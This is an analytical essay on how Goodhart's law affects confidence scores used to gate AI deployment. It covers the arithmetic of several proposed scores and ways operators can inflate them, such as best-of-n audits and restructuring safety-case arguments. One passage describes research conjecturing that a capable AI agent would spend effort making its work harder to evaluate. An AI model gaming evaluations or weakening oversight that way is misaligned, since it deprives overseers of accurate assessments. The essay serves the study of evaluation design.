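# Goodhart's law in deployment gates: what happens when a governance confidence score decides which AI systems are released

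## What a governance confidence score is and how it decides a deployment

A governance confidence score is a number, derived from audit evidence, that expresses how well the evidence supports releasing an AI system. Several recent proposals tie such a score to a deployment gate, a rule that lets a system move to a wider stage of use only if it meets stated conditions. In the simplest gate, the only condition is that the score reach a threshold. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a measure loses its value as a measure once it is used to steer people's behavior. This observation, known as Goodhart's law, applies to deployment gates because a company that wants to release its product has an incentive to raise the score, and may find easier ways to do so than making the product safer.

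Suppose a hospital has spent six months testing a system that reads chest X-rays, and the team running the trial now wants to use it on every ward. The team submits an audit file containing the system's accuracy on 5,000 past images, a breakdown of errors by age and sex, a log of the times radiologists overruled the system, and a security review. A review office condenses the file into a score of 0.91. The hospital set its threshold at 0.90 before the trial began, so the system goes to the wards, whereas a score of 0.89 would have kept it in the trial.

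Such a move from one stage to the next is called a promotion. The operator is the team or company that wants the promotion and can influence the score. The hospital cares about the 0.91 only as a sign of whether the system is safe enough to read X-rays on its wards. That safety is the target property, which is what the score should indicate. A false pass is a system that clears the gate but lacks the target property.

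### From audit file to verdict

Nobody can observe the target property on the day of the decision. Missed tumours, for example, come to light months later, if at all. The operator therefore runs tests and collects records to use as substitute evidence. An auditor or a program applies a formula to the evidence to get the score, and a release board or a line of code compares the score with the threshold. Every step involves somebody's choice. In the hospital, the team picked the 5,000 images, the review office decided how much weight to give the override log, and the board set the threshold at 0.90 rather than 0.95. A careful hospital would add a back-check, an independent repeat of an audit measurement that shows whether the first report was true. For example, an outsider might rerun the accuracy test on a few hundred of the images.

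Engineers in safety-critical industries have an older tool for the same problem, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Readers can find a weak step in a safety case and object to it, but to do the same with a score of 0.91 they would have to reopen the file. Scores are faster to use and easier to compare. A board can rank forty systems by score in a morning, and software can enforce a threshold without a board.

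### Confidence in the evidence, confidence in the system

The most careful account of what such a number might mean comes from Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, who see their work as an extension of safety cases and financial audit. Their rule is:

Take action D if and only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

D is a decision, such as "deploy this model into production", and E is all the available evidence about the system and its setting. Conf(D | E) is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how far the evidence justifies the decision, and τ(D) is the threshold the score must reach. The threshold depends on how much is at stake and which mistake would be worse, so it is high when lives depend on the system and lower for a minor software feature. Srivastava and Sah recommend no particular values, but they insist that the organisation set the threshold in advance. If the score falls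 short, the organisation can gather more evidence, add compensating controls or postpone the decision.

Conf is a claim about whether the evidence meets a standard, not the probability that the system is safe. Srivastava and Sah compare it to "guilty beyond reasonable doubt". In their example, two hospitals run the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced the model through a randomised rollout, so it can compare patients with and without it. It also logs every case in which a clinician disagrees with the model, monitors for drift, and keeps records that an outsider could verify. Hospital B let clinicians adopt the model as they liked. It has only the accuracy figure, with no comparison group or systematic record of disagreements. Only Hospital A can defend a high-confidence decision to deploy, although the model and its measured performance are the same at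 both hospitals.

Hospital B could therefore raise its score next year without changing the model, just by running a proper comparison and starting to log overrides. That is welcome, but it means gaming needs a narrower definition than usual. For a score about evidence, gaming is a rise that reflects neither a safer system nor better knowledge of how safe the system is. The ordinary definition is raising the score without a matching improvement in the target property, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Read crudely, it would cover Hospital B's honest trial, even though that trial might have gone against the model and lowered the score. An operator who runs only the tests it expects to pass takes no such risk, and the hospital learns almost nothing from the result.

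Srivastava and Sah call their score, Conf, a "conceptual construct" and do not prescribe a way to compute it. It could use Bayesian probabilities, structured expert judgement, or several other formalisms, provided that it meets four requirements. It must have rules for combining evidence from different sources. An independent party must be able to trace how the evidence led to the number. The number must respond coherently to new evidence. It must also be calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the claims made with that confidence prove true.

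The calibration requirement is hard to reconcile with the rest. It implies that of a hundred deployments approved at a confidence of 0.9, about ninety should prove to have been warranted. It is unclear what would show that a deployment was warranted, since one can rest on excellent evidence and still go badly, much as a jury can apply the right standard and convict an innocent person. If the organisation counts harms after release, Conf becomes a probability about the world, which Srivastava and Sah say it is not. But nobody can check calibration without counting some kind of outcome. They ask for the check only "where verifiable", and a designer who adopts their rule will have to decide which later outcomes count.

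### Three designs with arithmetic

Other authors have been willing to write down a formula. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, defines a Deployment Assurance Score as a weighted sum of four terms:

DAS = α(1 − FDI) + β(1 − ΔFPR) + γ(1 − ΔFNR) + δ(1 − TSZ), with α + β + γ + δ = 1

FDI, the Fairness Disagreement Index, measures how much different fairness metrics disagree about the same model. ΔFPR and ΔFNR are the differences in false positive and false negative rates between demographic groups. TSZ measures how sharply the disagreement changes when somebody adjusts the model's own cut-off, such as the similarity at which face-recognition software declares a match. If the four quantities had the invented values 0.10, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.20, equal weights would give a score of 0.885, while weights of 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.55 would give 0.851. With a threshold of 0.87, the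 system would pass under the first set of weights and be refused under the second. Alsayed chose the weights using judgement about the domain and leaves testing the score's sensitivity to them for later work. The score then feeds into a readiness classification that ranges from "Deployable" to "Blocked Deployment".

Every term in the formula measures the system, and none reflects how much testing was done, although Alsayed presents the result as confidence in deployment. A model tested on a hundred faces gets the same score as one tested on a hundred thousand if the gaps between demographic groups are the same, so the formula could not distinguish Hospital A from Hospital B. The measurement is also narrow, because software that is wrong half the time for every group has no gaps and so gets full marks on two of the four terms.

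Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, objects to single totals on principle. The AI Deployment Authorisation Score has five dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 100: Risk (R), Alignment (A), Externality (E), meaning effects on third parties, Control (C) and Auditability (T). The default rule for high-risk uses is:

APPROVED if min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ, otherwise DENIED

The threshold τ depends on the jurisdiction and the field of use, and Saparning allows each dimension to have its own. If the threshold is 70 for every dimension, a system that scores 95, 92, 90, 94 and 58 is not approved, even though its average is almost 86. Saparning compares this to an aircraft that is mechanically sound but grounded because its documentation is not in order. The rule approves systems that score *high* on every dimension, including Risk, which Saparning defines as the expected probability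 and severity of harm, and Externality, defined as the size of the impact on others. Before anybody could use the rule, the scales for those two dimensions would have to be reversed, so that 100 means the least harm.

Saparning adds several safeguards to this rule. Before any scoring, software checks that the file contains every type of evidence the policy requires. An approved system receives a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date, which the authority can revoke after a serious incident. Each score also has a confidence interval, and for safety-critical uses the lower end of that interval must clear the threshold too. More testing generally narrows the interval, so the decision in these cases depends on the amount of evidence as well as on the system itself.

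The only one of these designs with a large body of test results is for robots that pick up and place objects. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, awards a Confidence Score out of 100:

C = 0.30·SR + 0.20·CT + 0.25·CC + 0.15·EC + 0.10·Δ

The components are the rate of successful grasps (SR), the time per attempt (CT), collisions (CC), performance in unusual conditions (EC) and the comparison with a baseline (Δ). Kim ran eight controllers through 68 simulated industrial scenarios. A conventional scripted controller succeeded in all 68 and scored 76. A version of GR00T N1.6, a robot-control model from NVIDIA, succeeded in none, although it had succeeded 97.65% of the time in a different simulator. It still scored 49. It received the full 25 points for collisions because it never hit anything, and it received points for speed because its failed attempts took 2.2 seconds on average.

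A threshold of 45 would have released a robot that never picks anything up, and a threshold of 80 would have rejected the controller that never failed. A threshold between 50 and 76 separates the two, but nobody could have known that before seeing the results. Kim uses the score to rank the controllers, not to decide which ones pass. To pass, a controller must meet five separate conditions, including a grasp success rate of at least 92% and no collisions.

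*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) likewise pairs a calculated index with yes-or-no conditions that halt a release if the system breaches any critical requirement. Several authors who have considered a single total have chosen not to rely on it alone, because strength in one area can hide a failure in another. This problem differs from Goodhart's law because it can occur even if no operator tries to raise the total.

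### Scores in software pipelines

Software teams already let automated checks block a release, and their pipelines show most directly how evidence becomes a number and the number decides the release. ASDD's *Governance Model* describes a pipeline in which AI agents write a specification, validate it, design the software and then write the code. Each agent attaches a number between 0 and 1 to its output. The pipeline multiplies these numbers and halts if the product is below 0.65. In the worked example, the four agents produce 0.86, 0.91, 0.81 and 0.76. Each number meets that agent's own minimum, but the product is about 0.48, so the pipeline stops.

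Unlike anything in the two-hospitals example, these inputs are each agent's "assessment of its own output quality", as ASDD puts it, rather than audit evidence or a measurement made by somebody else. Their product would equal the chance that all four outputs are sound only if each number were an accurate probability that an output is sound, given that the earlier ones were. If every agent is overconfident by a tenth, the product is overconfident by much more, and multiplying the scores does not reveal the error. ASDD also has human safeguards, which are the part of the arrangement most like an audit. A human lead must sign off every phase, and when people frequently overrule a particular agent, that is a signal to review its thresholds.

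*Automated Governance Maturity Model*, by Flannery, Ignácio and colleagues, describes a similar score with less at stake. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for cloud software, hosts the model. An organisation grades itself by ticking off the governance practices it follows. Every item counts equally, and the percentage ticked becomes a grade, with an A for 80% or more and an F for less than 35%. One item is that the organisation automatically evaluates services before it approves their deployment, but the grade describes the organisation, and no release depends on it.

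Most of these designs are proposals from one author (Alsayed, Saparning, Kim) or two (Srivastava and Sah). Alsayed tried the Deployment Assurance Score on face recognition, Kim's results come from simulation, and Saparning offers a specification and a plan for persuading insurers to adopt it. ASDD names no organisation that runs its pipeline. None of this shows that a hospital, a bank or an AI developer today bases a release decision on one number. Nobody has yet observed how operators respond to these scores over several years, so evidence about what they would do has to come from other fields in which a measurement has long been used to decide who may proceed.

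### What Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell claimed

People cite several versions of Goodhart's law, which make different claims. Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces the sentence in a historical note. His claim is about a relationship between two quantities. For example, a developer might look back over fifty past systems, scored when scores did not affect release decisions, and find that those with high scores caused fewer incidents. If Goodhart is right, that relationship will tend to weaken once the developer starts using the scores to decide which systems to release.

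The popular version is blunter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship, places the sentence on page 308 of an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was adapting a remark by Keith Hoskin. It omits Goodhart's "tend to", and so no longer suggests that the damage might be partial. In *‘Improving ratings’*, Strathern (1997) was writing about the inspection of British universities, and she was concerned with more than bad measurement. She argued that audit has "a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits".

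That second concern has an earlier source in the work of the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who presented a version of his paper on social programmes in 1974 and published it two years later. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) argued that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. His example was school test scores, which may be a good guide to what pupils know under ordinary teaching. When the scores become the goal of teaching, they stop being a good guide and the teaching gets worse. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell and Goodhart with noticing the problem independently, Campbell first.

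For a deployment gate, Campbell's law is the more worrying of the two. Goodhart's sentence implies that a board may end up with an uninformative score. Campbell's law also implies that engineers may spend their time on whatever raises the score, and that the systems may end up less safe than they would have been without one. Campbell's law is more useful to a designer than Strathern's slogan because it treats the problem as a matter of degree. If the pressure grows with reliance on the score, a score used as one input among several should be distorted less than one that decides alone. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise describe a metric that can improve a system up to a point, after which further optimisation does nothing or causes harm. None of these claims requires anyone to cheat, since a teacher who drills pupils on last year's paper may sincerely believe that it helps them.

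Saparning names Goodhart's law and claims that three safeguards reduce its effect: a high score on one dimension cannot offset a low score on another, every score must be supported by documents, and regulators can tighten the thresholds when they detect gaming. The first safeguard removes one way to game the score, but an operator can still focus on raising whichever dimension is lowest. Saparning does not test whether the three safeguards together are enough.

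If a high score gets a system released and a low one gets it blocked, the score is a target for the operator. Alsayed describes the Deployment Assurance Score as "an operational governance construct rather than a standalone optimization target", but Goodhart's condition is that somebody puts pressure on the measure for purposes of control, regardless of what its inventor intended. Alsayed's own framework adds to this pressure because it measures the progress of a repair as the score after the repair minus the score before it. A team that must show progress on that definition has to raise the score.

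The disclaimer could still matter if people acted on it. Alsayed also writes that the readiness classes should support human interpretation and not automate the release, so a board can refuse a system with an excellent score or ask for evidence that the formula ignores. An outsider can count how often a board does either. If it has never departed from the score in two years, the operators will have noticed that the score decides the release.

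## Predicting what operators will do once the score decides promotion

Once an operator notices that the score decides the release, it can respond in several ways, some of them welcome. It can repair the system, concentrate on the failures that auditors count, learn the habits of one particular auditor, or falsify a log. Teachers have a similar range of options when they prepare pupils for high-stakes tests. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) quotes Daniel Koretz's list of seven: work more effectively, teach more, work harder, reallocate time, align lessons with the test, coach, and cheat. Advocates of such tests want the first three.

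The argument for expecting the less welcome responses has four premises:

1. The score captures only part of the target property.
2. Promotion is worth something to the operator.
3. The operator can raise the score more cheaply than it can make the system safer.
4. Checking does not close the gap between the score and the target property.

If all four premises hold, an operator that follows its own interest will try to raise the score, and the score will rise more than safety does. But each premise is false for some gates, and if any one is false, the conclusion doesn't follow.

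### What the score leaves out

In a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, a worker whose employer can measure only some tasks shifts effort from the tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts this multi-task model to AI systems trained to score well on an evaluation. The agent in the paper is the AI system, but the mathematics requires only an agent with limited resources that responds to an evaluation, so the model can also apply to a company facing a deployment gate.

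The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, and each extra hour on a quality brings less than the hour before. The evaluation covers some of the qualities and misses the rest. Wang and Huang assume that the agent behaves as if each quality had the following weight:

measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

Here w is the quality's true importance and r is its weight in the evaluation. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation drives the agent's effort, as opposed to the agent's own concern for the goal.

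Suppose the team behind the hospital's X-ray system has 100 hours before the audit. It can split them between improving accuracy on standard images, which the review office measures, and improving the handling of blurred and mislabelled images, which nobody measures. Each quality is worth the square root of the hours spent on it, and the system's true value is the sum of the two. A team that cares only about the patients spends 50 hours on each. The score is then √50, or about 7.07, and the true value is about 14.14.

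When promotion depends on the score, with λ at 0.8 and r and w both at 1, the effective weights become 1 and 0.2. Because returns follow square roots, the best split of hours is proportional to the squares of the weights, 1 to 0.04, so the team spends about 96 hours on standard images and 4 on the difficult ones. The score the board sees rises 39% to 9.81, but the true value falls to 11.77, 17% below what the team could have achieved.

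| λ | Hours on measured quality | Score | Unmeasured quality | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 0.2 | 61 | 7.81 | 6.25 | 14.06 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 9.81 | 1.96 | 11.77 |

Most of the loss occurs at high values of λ. The team loses less than 1% of the true value at λ = 0.2 and about 5% at λ = 0.5. This fits Campbell's claim that distortion grows with reliance on the indicator.

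Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, the agent always puts less effort into unmeasured qualities than is ideal, which lowers the true value. Their baseline is the same total effort, ideally divided. A hospital deciding whether to have a gate at all should instead compare the result with what the team would do without one, which might be less than 100 hours of work. In the example, the gate leads to a better system, despite the uneven effort, if the team would otherwise have worked fewer than about 69 hours, divided evenly. But the total can mislead, because a gain on standard images doesn't help if the fatal errors happen on blurred ones.

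The premise that the score is partial fails when only one quality matters or when the evaluation covers every quality that does. Wang and Huang think full coverage is possible in formal verification, where engineers prove mathematically that software meets a specification, but unrealistic for AI in general. The premise also matters less when qualities improve together. For example, work on standard images might also improve performance on blurred ones that the evaluation leaves out, though perhaps by less than if they were measured.

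Covering all of a system's qualities gets harder as it gains tools, such as a web browser or access to patient records. Wang and Huang count at least one quality for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact. If half of all pairs interact, a system with 10 tools has about 32 qualities to check and a system with 40 has 430. A review office that runs three checks per tool would cover over 90% of the first system's qualities and 28% of the second's. These percentages count trivial and dangerous interactions equally, so an office that picks its checks well could cover much more than 28% of the qualities that matter.

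Wang and Huang also argue that an evaluator who reports a single number covers only one quality, however much information went into it. That seems wrong even in their own model, because the agent there pursues a single weighted total, and a total made up of ten measured qualities gives it a reason to work on all ten. The coverage of a governance confidence score therefore depends on how many qualities carry weight in it.

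### What promotion is worth, and what people come to believe

Nobody has a reason to game a gate if passing brings no benefit. A research group that will publish its results either way has little to gain from a flattering score. A company that must pay for every tumour its software misses has something to gain from promotion, but it also has a strong reason to care about the qualities the audit ignores, so its λ in the model is low. The people who prepare the audit file may have different incentives from their company, for example if they earn a bonus at launch and have moved to other jobs by the time the claims arrive.

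Removing the bonus may not be enough, because people drift towards a measure for other reasons too. Accounting researchers call it surrogation when managers come to treat a measure as the thing it stands for. For instance, a manager responsible for satisfying customers starts to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler coined the term in *Lost in Translation* (2012). In their experiments, managers acted as if the measure were the strategy, even when maximising the measure worked against the strategy. Paying them according to the measure strengthened this tendency, which persisted when the experimenters removed the payment or changed it so that maximising the measure came at a cost. Payment strengthened the tendency less when it depended on several measures of the same strategy.

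Choi, Hecht and Tayler found in a 2013 follow-up study that managers who had helped select the strategy were less prone to surrogation, but that merely taking part in the discussion did not have the same effect. Jeremiah Bentley reported in 2019 that people who distort their decisions to suit a measure then tend to change their beliefs about how well it tracks the outcome. In that study, letting people explain their decisions in writing reduced both the distortion and the surrogation. Paul Black and colleagues found in 2021 that managers can surrogate on a measure just from being shown it, even when no pay is tied to it.

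If release teams behave like these managers, λ will change over time. A team that neglected blurred images to win promotion may come to believe that blurred images hardly matter, and keep neglecting them after the hospital drops the score. The experiments concern business strategy, so we can only guess how large the effect would be at a deployment gate. Designers still have a reason not to rely on an operator's good faith, because a sincere operator can mistake the score for safety.

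### When the cheapest way to pass is to improve the system

The best reply from defenders of gates concerns the premise about effort. Operators choose the easiest route to a pass, but a designer can sometimes make a real improvement the easiest route. Kleinberg and Raghavan work out exactly when this is possible.

Their main example is a classroom. A student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework, and the teacher sees only the marks. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 marks each to the test and the homework, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If the grade depends only on the test, the student does best by cheating, and if it depends only on the homework, by copying. But if each counts for half, an hour of studying adds 2 to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. As long as each further hour of an activity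 adds as many marks as the first, studying is the best choice whenever the test's weight is between one third and two thirds.

A weighted sum can make studying worthwhile only if cheating and copying can't earn the same marks in less time. To replace an hour of studying, this student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 of copying, or 80 minutes in total. If studying added only 1 mark to each score, 20 minutes of cheating and 20 of copying would replace that hour, and no choice of weights could make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a more complicated formula would not help, provided that better marks never lower the grade and some improvement always raises it. If such a formula can induce the effort the teacher wants, so can a weighted sum. When no weighted sum works, the teacher therefore needs different evidence.

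The hospital can apply the same idea by measuring both the X-ray system's accuracy on the review office's test images and how often radiologists overrule it. Repairing the system improves both measurements. Tuning it to those images improves only the accuracy figure, and making overrides tedious to log reduces only the override count. A gate that uses both measurements can favour repair even if each one, taken alone, takes less effort to game than to improve through repair.

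Kleinberg and Raghavan argue that keeping the rule secret is not a robust solution, because people learn about it from the decisions, and insiders learn first. They also consider a rule that nobody can influence, which would remove gaming but also the reason to improve.

Their result assumes that the operator calculates correctly, that the designer knows how effort turns into evidence, and that the operator wants the highest score it can get. At a gate, the operator may want only to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies that case, with agents who try to pass with reasonably high probability and may not fully understand the rule. The substitution argument still applies, but the operator now games the score to save time rather than to score higher. It also stops improving the system once it expects to clear the threshold, so scores tend to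 cluster just above the threshold.

Paperwork is the evidence most likely to fail the substitution test. de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, gave the language model Llama 3.1 70B a written policy and 300 invented banking cases. The model could approve a case, decline it, or defer it for human review with reasons. In 27% of the deferrals, the reasons were empty, such as a remark that the case was complex and needed further review. The researchers then added fixed rules that decided many clear-cut cases without the model, and the share of empty deferrals fell to 7%.

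Part of that large apparent improvement in the reasoning is an effect of the scoring, because the fixed rules produce deferrals from a template that gets full marks by construction. About 41% of the deferrals the model still wrote itself were empty. The rules may well have helped reviewers, since the template cites the exact limit a case breached, and the decisions also became more accurate. But a gate that scored only the quality of the reasons would have rewarded the template, which takes almost no effort to produce. The exact rates are uncertain, because the model made few deferrals under the written policy alone.

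### What checking catches

Checks can make gaming less profitable than repair. Suppose promotion is worth £1 million to an operator, a real repair costs £300,000 and a cosmetic fix costs £50,000. Gaming the score with a cosmetic fix saves £250,000. If the checker catches a fraction p of cosmetic fixes, and an operator who is caught loses the promotion, gaming loses p × £1 million on average. Repair is therefore the better choice when p is above one in four. Adding a £1 million fine lowers that threshold to one in eight.

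The calculation works for false reports, but it doesn't help with the team that spent 96 of its 100 hours on standard images, because that team reported nothing false. A back-check would confirm its score of 9.81. To catch this kind of neglect, a checker has to look at something that isn't in the audit file. A hospital scandal in England shows how many checkers can fail to do so.

The Mid Staffordshire trust ran the main hospital in Stafford. Its fairly new board had largely replaced the previous one because of concerns about the trust's performance. The board sought promotion to foundation trust, a status that gives an NHS hospital more independence from central government, and won it between 2005 and 2008. The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), chaired by Robert Francis, established that "conditions of appalling care" flourished at the hospital during the same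 period.

Five official bodies had examined or rated the trust. The regional health authority and the Department of Health scrutinised it before it applied. Monitor, the regulator of foundation trusts, also assessed it, and the NHS Litigation Authority rated its risk management. The trust appeared largely compliant with the standards of the Healthcare Commission, which regulated quality. The Commission's annual assessment relied on hospital boards to declare publicly whether they met its standards, backed up by random inspections and inspections of hospitals that looked risky. Local scrutiny committees and patient groups found no systemic failings either.

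Other evidence suggested the opposite. When the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, announced the inquiry in 2010, he told Parliament that the trust's mortality rates had been significantly above average since 2003 and that its record on serious complaints was poor. Attention to the mortality rates helped uncover the truth, but Francis gives most of the credit to a determined group of patients and relatives who kept complaining. He concluded that even after the Healthcare Commission began investigating, patients remained at risk for another year without adequate intervention.

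Francis attributes the board's failure partly to putting national targets for access to care, financial balance and foundation trust status ahead of acceptable care. This is an example of the multi-task model, since waiting times and budgets counted towards promotion and the care of patients on the wards hardly did. Francis says the wider system missed the problem partly because it measured compliance in ways that did not focus on the effect on patients. He also found that institutions gave more weight to good news than to bad, and that organisations assumed somebody else was responsible for monitoring.

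The case is an imperfect test of a deployment gate. There was no single score, and Francis also blames a culture that tolerated poor standards, which might have harmed patients even with no promotion to chase. The case also doesn't show that board members lied. Lansley described a board that had shut itself off from what was happening in its own hospital, so it could have declared itself compliant in good faith. But the case is evidence against a common defence of gates, that several layers of review will catch what one layer misses. Extra reviewers help only if they look at different evidence and don't check less carefully because others have approved.

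### Four ways for the score and safety to come apart

Misdirected effort is only one way a score loses its value. Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into four categories, and their classification suits deployment gates well because their basic model has a regulator who accepts whatever scores above a threshold.

*Regressional* effects come from luck, because a board that selects high scores also selects measurements that happened to err upwards. Suppose the true safety of submitted systems averages 0.80 and the errors in the score vary as much as true safety does. Systems that score 0.90 then have an average true safety of 0.85. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the one effect that no choice of measure can avoid. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest to beat, since a board that knows the typical size of the errors can mark high scores down by the right amount.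 *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that this does not seem to be what Goodhart was talking about. The objection has some force, since the effect occurs even if no operator knows that the score exists.

*Extremal* effects appear when a score goes beyond the range in which people learned what it means. Imagine that radiologists overruled past systems in between 5% and 20% of cases, and that the systems with fewer overrides made fewer mistakes. A new system has an override rate of 0.1%. It may be excellent, or the radiologists may have stopped checking its answers. The records cannot show which, because no earlier system had a rate close to 0.1%. According to *Embedded Agency*, this kind of effect is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change can be abrupt.

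*Causal* effects come from acting on a correlation without knowing what produced it. For example, teams with thorough documentation may have built safer systems because experienced engineers do both well. If a regulator notices the correlation, adds documentation to the score and gives every team templates, the documentation will improve but the systems will be no safer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from the training of language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained on people's ratings may reward length, and selecting for its reward then produces longer answers that are no better.

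*Adversarial* effects require somebody with different aims from the regulator's. They include the false log and the tedious override form, but an operator can also cause them without breaking any rule. Suppose an operator trains ten versions of a system, all with a true safety of 0.87, and the audit has a typical error of 0.02. A single version has about a 7% chance of reaching the hospital's threshold of 0.90. If the operator has all ten audited and submits the best result, the chance rises to 50%, even though every audit was honest. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a non-causal cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The operator has made the regressional effect worse by adding its own selection, without changing the systems or the measurement.

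A designer who discovers a false pass will want to know which of the four produced it, because the remedies differ, but the false pass alone isn't enough to tell. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) insist in *EvalSafetyGap* that each category needs evidence of its own mechanism, not just a symptom that fits. Repeating the audit can isolate luck, since a lucky error is unlikely to recur. Telling an honest causal mistake from an adversarial one usually requires knowing what the operator did before the audit and why.

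### How bad the effect can get

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that the damage from Goodhart's law can range from almost none to total. They write the score as the goal plus an error and examine what happens to the goal as the threshold rises without limit. If there is no Goodhart effect, the score stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum. In the benign case the goal still reaches its maximum, but among the systems that pass, a higher score no longer indicates a better system. In the weak case the goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum.

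The result is benign if the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution and the goal varies more than the error. For a high threshold m, measured from the average score, the average goal among the systems that pass is roughly

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. If a is 4, b is 1 and the two are unrelated, every point added to the threshold adds 0.8 of a point to the goal. A board in this position can rely on a high threshold, but it should not read much into which of the successful systems scored highest.

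The condition on the variances matters at a gate because the teams with the worst systems have the most to gain from exaggeration. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, errors are large and tend to favour bad systems. The fraction is then −0.25, so each increase in the threshold makes the approved systems worse on average.

Rare but very large errors in the score are even more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds only a very weak effect when errors follow a normal distribution. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, a higher score indicates a worse system among the top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case in which the systems with the lowest goal values also tend to have the largest errors. In one example, with a smallest error of 1 and a shape parameter of 3, the goal averages 1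 across all systems but about 0.0025 among those that score above 20, almost all of which score that high because of error.

A governance score capped at 1 or 100 can only be wrong by a limited amount, so these results do not carry over exactly. They still suggest that a designer can tolerate many small errors but should look for occasional huge ones, such as a score inflated by a test set that leaked into the training data. Such errors can fill the top of the ranking with bad systems, and a higher threshold will not remove them.

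Majka and El-Mhamdi say that they considered no malicious or adversarial player. Wang and Huang consider one, but only in an unproved conjecture. Their theorem covers what they call the Goodhart regime, in which the agent only reallocates its effort and the evaluation stays fixed. They conjecture that above some level of capability an agent enters a Campbell regime, in which it spends part of its resources on making its work harder to evaluate. A weak agent gains more from improving its work, but a capable one has already made the easy improvements, so at some point it gains more from weakening the evaluation. If they are right, then within some range of capability, a more capable agent leaves the people relying on it worse off.

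The proof is incomplete because Wang and Huang have not shown in general that the net benefit of manipulation keeps rising with capability. They also assume that evaluation coverage never increases as agents become more capable, which they call plausible but not undeniable. This assumption is the weaker part of the argument, since auditors can acquire better tools too. The conjecture does not require the agent to be an AI system. For example, a well-funded company could submit a file too long and intricate for a small review office to follow, and asking for more evidence would then only make the file longer.

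## Computing the score

An operator can often raise its score without changing the system or gathering new evidence, because someone has to decide how to word the claims, how to combine them and how much weight to give each one. Any of these decisions can move the total across the threshold.

### Combining claims

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building safety cases. It starts from one main claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each rests directly on evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies it to part of an argument that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This part claims that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days.

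Three smaller claims support the main claim: that monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, that staff update the safety case within five days, and that the developer switches the system off within one more day. Each smaller claim has one figure for how well the evidence supports it and another for a side condition that must hold for the evidence to count. A seventh figure covers the step from the three claims to the main one.

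Assurance 2.0 originally offered two ways to combine such figures. The product method multiplies them:

confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

The sum-of-doubts method defines doubt as 1 minus confidence and subtracts all the doubts from 1:

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − p₇)]

If the doubts add up to more than 1, the result counts as zero. Only the product method requires the claims to be independent, although Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods. However the claims are related, the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances of being false, so the sum of doubts always gives a lower limit on the chance that all the claims are true.

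The fragment scored 0.2 by the product method and zero by the sum of doubts, using invented figures of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the evidence, plus figures for the side conditions. Barrett and colleagues calculated that, if all seven figures were equal, each would have to be about 0.993 for the fragment to score 0.95 under either method. They doubt that a developer could justify such confidence in claims about future attacks, and the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case.

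An operator that can't reach 0.993 can more easily restructure the argument. Suppose an assessor gives each of the seven components 0.98. The product is 0.868, which fails a threshold of 0.90. The operator then presents the same argument as three components, including each side condition in the claim it belongs to, and the assessor gives each component 0.98. The product is now 0.941, so the system passes. Switching to the more cautious sum-of-doubts formula doesn't help, since its score also rises, from 0.86 to 0.94.

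The error comes from the figures given to merged components, not from the multiplication. A component that combines two claims at 0.98 should get about 0.96, and one that combines three should get 0.94, which would leave the total at 0.868. Merging raises the score if assessors judge one component at a time and find 0.98 as reasonable for a large component as for a small one. Somebody may do this deliberately, or by accident while tidying a diagram. A designer can guard against it by fixing the structure of the argument before anybody assigns figures, or by having assessors rate a merged component both as a whole and in parts.

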